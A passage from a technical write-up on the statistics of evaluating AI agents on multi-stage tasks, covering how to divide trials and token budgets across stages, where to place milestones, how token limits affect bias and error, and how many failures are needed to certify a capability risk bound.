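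Stopping some runs early doesn't always help. A theorem in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to runs whose outcome depends on something that happens only at the end, so a shortened run gives no information about it. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs but has the budget for only 25 at full length. In the worst case, every method of estimating the score of all 100 has a typical error of at least 6.9 percentage points. If the budget covers 50 full runs, the minimum error falls to 4.0 points.

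### How many trials each stage should get

Let pᵢ be the success rate at stage i, nᵢ the number of trials and cᵢ the average cost of one trial. The relative variance of the measured success rate, which is its variance divided by pᵢ², is (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ). Noble (1991), in *First Order Allocation*, gives an exact formula for the relative variance of a product of independent averages. When every stage has enough trials, it is close to the sum of the stages' relative variances:

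(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)/(nₖpₖ)

One more trial at stage i lowers its term by about (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢ²pᵢ) and costs cᵢ. If a token bought a larger reduction at one stage than at another, the evaluator could gain by moving tokens there. The best division therefore makes the reduction per token equal at all stages, which means that

nᵢ is proportional to √((1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢcᵢ))

Noble proves that this allocation is best for large numbers of trials when every trial uses the same number of tokens. The adjustment for unequal token use comes from the argument about tokens. A stage gets more trials if the agent rarely passes it and fewer if each trial uses many tokens.

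Suppose every stage-1 trial uses 1 million tokens and half of them succeed. Stage-2 trials use 14.4 million tokens on average and 20% succeed. The rule gives √(0.5/(0.5 × 1)) = 1 for stage 1 and √(0.8/(0.2 × 14.4)) = 0.53 for stage 2, so the evaluator should run about 53 stage-2 trials for every 100 stage-1 trials. A budget of 1 billion tokens allows about 116 stage-1 trials and 61 stage-2 trials. The chained estimate then averages 10%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

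Running equal numbers of trials at each stage, as Højmark and colleagues did, would be almost as good here. The budget covers 65 trials per stage, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The rule matters much more when a short stage is hard and a long one is easy. If the agent passes a 1-million-token stage 5% of the time and a 15-million-token stage 90% of the time, the evaluator should run about 50 trials of the short stage for each trial of the long one. Running equal numbers of trials would take nearly ten times the budget to reach the same precision.

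The evaluator doesn't know the success rates beforehand, so Noble suggests estimating them in a pilot whose size grows with the square root of the total number of trials. For two stages with success rates of 50% and 10%, equal costs and 100 total trials, the pilot has about 12 trials, six per stage. But all six trials of the 10% stage fail 53% of the time, and the allocation formula then divides by zero. It seems safer to continue the pilot until each stage has had a few successes. The evaluator could also spend the same amount on every stage, which for k stages gives at most k times the smallest possible variance.

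#### Fresh states and repeated ones

These formulas treat all trials as independent. If stage-2 trials start from states saved from the agent's own stage-1 successes, stage 1 should get more trials than the rule gives, because its successes also supply the starting states.

When trials start from states that come from another source, the evaluator has to choose between preparing more states and repeating trials from the same ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between attempts at one task, and the same calculation works for prepared states. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time from half of the states and 10% from the other half. The standard error of the measured success rate is 5 percentage points with one trial from each of 100 states, but 13 points with ten trials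 from each of ten states.

Preparing a state can cost more than running a trial. If it costs s and a trial costs c, the best number of trials per state is

√((s/c) × (w/v))

where w is the average variance of a single outcome within a state (0.09 here) and v is the variance of the success rate between states (0.16). If a state costs as much as 16 trials, the evaluator should run three trials from each.

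#### Where to put the milestones

An evaluator who can choose the milestones can also reduce the error by making the stages' success rates as equal as possible, which minimizes the variance according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). A full-run rate of 1 in 400 could come from two stages with rates of 1/20 each, or from rates of 1/2 and 1/200. With equal numbers of trials per stage, the uneven split has about five times the variance.

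*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) adds the condition that the chance of passing the next stage should not depend on the state in which the previous stage ended. By this standard, a working server login is probably a better milestone than a half-written program, whose quality can vary a lot.

### What a higher limit does to cost and success

Suppose the full-run budget in the two-stage example is now 51 million tokens, which leaves 50 million for stage 2. Of the stage-2 trials, 5% finish within 4 million tokens, after 2 million on average. Another 15% finish between 4 and 16 million, after 10 million on average, and 5% finish between 16 and 50 million, after 30 million on average. The other 75% never finish. The true full-run success rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%.

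The evaluator again has a billion tokens and uses the square-root rule. The last column combines the random error with the distance between the average estimate and 12.5%.

| Stage-2 limit (millions) | Stage-2 success rate | Average cost of a stage-2 trial (millions) | Trials of stages 1 and 2 | Average chained estimate | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
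| 4 | 5% | 3.9 | 104 and 230 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 20% | 14.4 | 116 and 61 | 10% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 25% | 40.6 | 83 and 23 | 12.5% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million leaves only about a quarter as many stage-2 trials, but those trials produce slightly more successes (about 12 instead of 11). The longer trials also give a more precise estimate, with the standard error falling from 30% of the estimate to 27%.

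This happens because the stage's contribution to the error depends on c(1 − p)/p, the expected cost per success multiplied by the failure rate. If a higher limit lowers the cost per success, it also lowers this quantity. AISI suggested setting the budget at the low point of the cost-per-success curve. Up to that point, longer trials don't reduce relative precision, but beyond it the evaluator has to trade one for the other.

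Raising the limit per trial from 16 to 50 million tokens removes a bias of 2.5 points but nearly doubles the standard error for the same total budget. With a total budget of a billion tokens, the 16-million limit gives the smaller total error. Above about 2.4 billion, the 50-million limit does, since extra trials reduce the standard error but not the bias.

Total error is a poor guide for an inability argument because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimates are more dangerous. With the 4-million limit, two standard errors above the estimate is 4%, less than a third of the true rate, so the evaluator would report a narrow interval that lies entirely below the true rate. It is better to use the longest limit that the full run allows and accept a wider interval.

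How much a higher token limit adds to token use also depends on how often the agent gives up before reaching the limit. Suppose 90% of trials fail. If 80% of those failures reach the limit, raising it by a million tokens adds at most 720,000 tokens to the average trial. If only 20% reach it, because the agent usually gives up, the same increase adds at most 180,000.

### When every trial fails

The square-root rule can't be used if the agent fails every trial of a stage, because the estimated success rate is then zero and the relative variance is undefined. The evaluator can still work out which success rates the failures rule out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures are needed to rule out a given rate and how to divide the trials among the stages. They use the model of reset rules in which 40 failures covered 169 attempts (185 by a computer-assisted proof) if each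 failure erased everything, and 10 if the agent kept its progress.

To certify a risk bound, the evaluator fixes the number of trials at each stage in advance. If every trial fails, the evaluator declares that the agent's chance of completing the task within B attempts is at most ε. If any trial succeeds, the evaluator declares nothing. For 97.5% confidence, the evaluator must choose the trials so that an agent whose chance is above ε has at most a 1 in 40 chance of failing all of them. The probability that a certified agent is safe also depends on how common dangerous agents are, so it need not be 97.5%.

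An agent gets B = 1 million attempts at a four-stage task, and the evaluator wants the risk that it completes all four stages to stay below 1 in 10,000. If every failure erases all progress, the risk is about B × p⁴, where p is the chance of passing a stage on one attempt. The risk reaches the bound when p is 0.32%. An agent with that success rate has a 0.9968ᴺ chance of failing N trials in a row, which drops to 1 in 40 at about 1,200 trials. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the risk is about (Bp)⁴/24 and reaches the bound when p is about 1 in 4.5 million. The evaluator then needs about 16 million failures in a row to meet the same 1 in 40 threshold.

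The same formulas give the figures for a single checkpoint. The last column assumes $10 per trial, AISI's average for cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| What a failure erases | Failures needed, all stages together | Cost at $10 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 1,200 | $12,000 |
| Everything since a checkpoint after stage 3 | about 7,900 | $79,000 |
| Everything since a checkpoint after stage 2 | about 31,000 | $310,000 |
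| Nothing | about 16 million | $160 million |

Ten times as many attempts would require 1.8 times as many failures in the top row and ten times as many in the bottom row.

Even a harmless agent can fail to get a certificate. If each failure erases all progress and the agent succeeds at each stage 0.1% of the time, its risk over a million attempts is about 1 in a million, a hundredth of the bound. But there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 1,200 trials succeeds, and one success is enough to deny the certificate. The evaluator can't switch to a rule that tolerates one success after seeing the results, because the error guarantee holds only for the rule fixed beforehand.

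#### Dividing the trials among the stages

When the agent is unlikely to complete any stretch between checkpoints within B attempts, the best division approaches an equal number of trials at every stage as B grows and the risk bound shrinks. If the evaluator tests one stage less than the others, a dangerous agent could be relatively good at that stage and still fail every trial. An evaluator who put 70% of the trials on one of four stages and 10% on each of the others would need about 54% more trials than with an equal split.

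Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues measure the budget in trials rather than tokens. If trials at different stages use different numbers of tokens, the same reasoning leads to giving each stage an equal share of the tokens instead of an equal number of trials. When trials at two stages use 1 million and 4 million tokens each, splitting the tokens equally gives the same assurance as running equal numbers of trials, with 20% fewer tokens.

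Stages that the agent would almost certainly complete within B attempts should get a negligible share. An agent can fail hundreds of trials at such a stage and still succeed given enough attempts. With a checkpoint after stage 3, the agent passes stage 4 on about 0.046% of attempts, so it needs about 2,200 attempts on average, a tiny part of its million. Failures at stage 4 therefore add almost nothing, and all 7,900 should come from the first three stages.

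A stage between these cases gets a partial share of the trials. If the agent would rarely complete a stretch of three stages, and would succeed at another single stage about twice in a million attempts, the single stage should get about 15% of the trials and each of the other three about 28%.

These shares are limits for large budgets and small risks, so the best division for a small budget can differ slightly. With two stages, three attempts, full reset and a success rate of 10% at the bound, the first stage should get 48.65% of the trials. If the agent keeps all its progress, giving each stage the same number of trials is best at every budget.

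#### Trial length when nothing succeeds

The stage limit still matters because each attempt in the model is as long as a stage trial. Suppose the agent has a fixed token budget for all its attempts and uses the full limit on each one. Doubling the limit then halves the number of attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the number of failures needed also halves, so the evaluator's total token use stays at about 16 times the agent's budget in this example. If every failure erases all progress, the number of failures needed falls by only 16%, so doubling the limit raises the evaluator's total token use by about 68%.

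Longer trials are still safer. An agent that always needs 3 million tokens fails every trial limited to 1 million, so even after 16 million such failures, an evaluator would know nothing about how it performs when it can continue past that limit. The transport assumption is false for such an agent, so the assumption is doubtful if most of the trials were cut off.

The counts also leave out the work of preparing states. When every trial fails, the evaluator has no successful runs by the agent to copy states from, so an expert or another agent has to complete the earlier stages. In the least demanding case in the table, with about 290 trials at each of four stages, the evaluator would have to prepare nearly 900 states to give every trial after stage 1 a fresh one.
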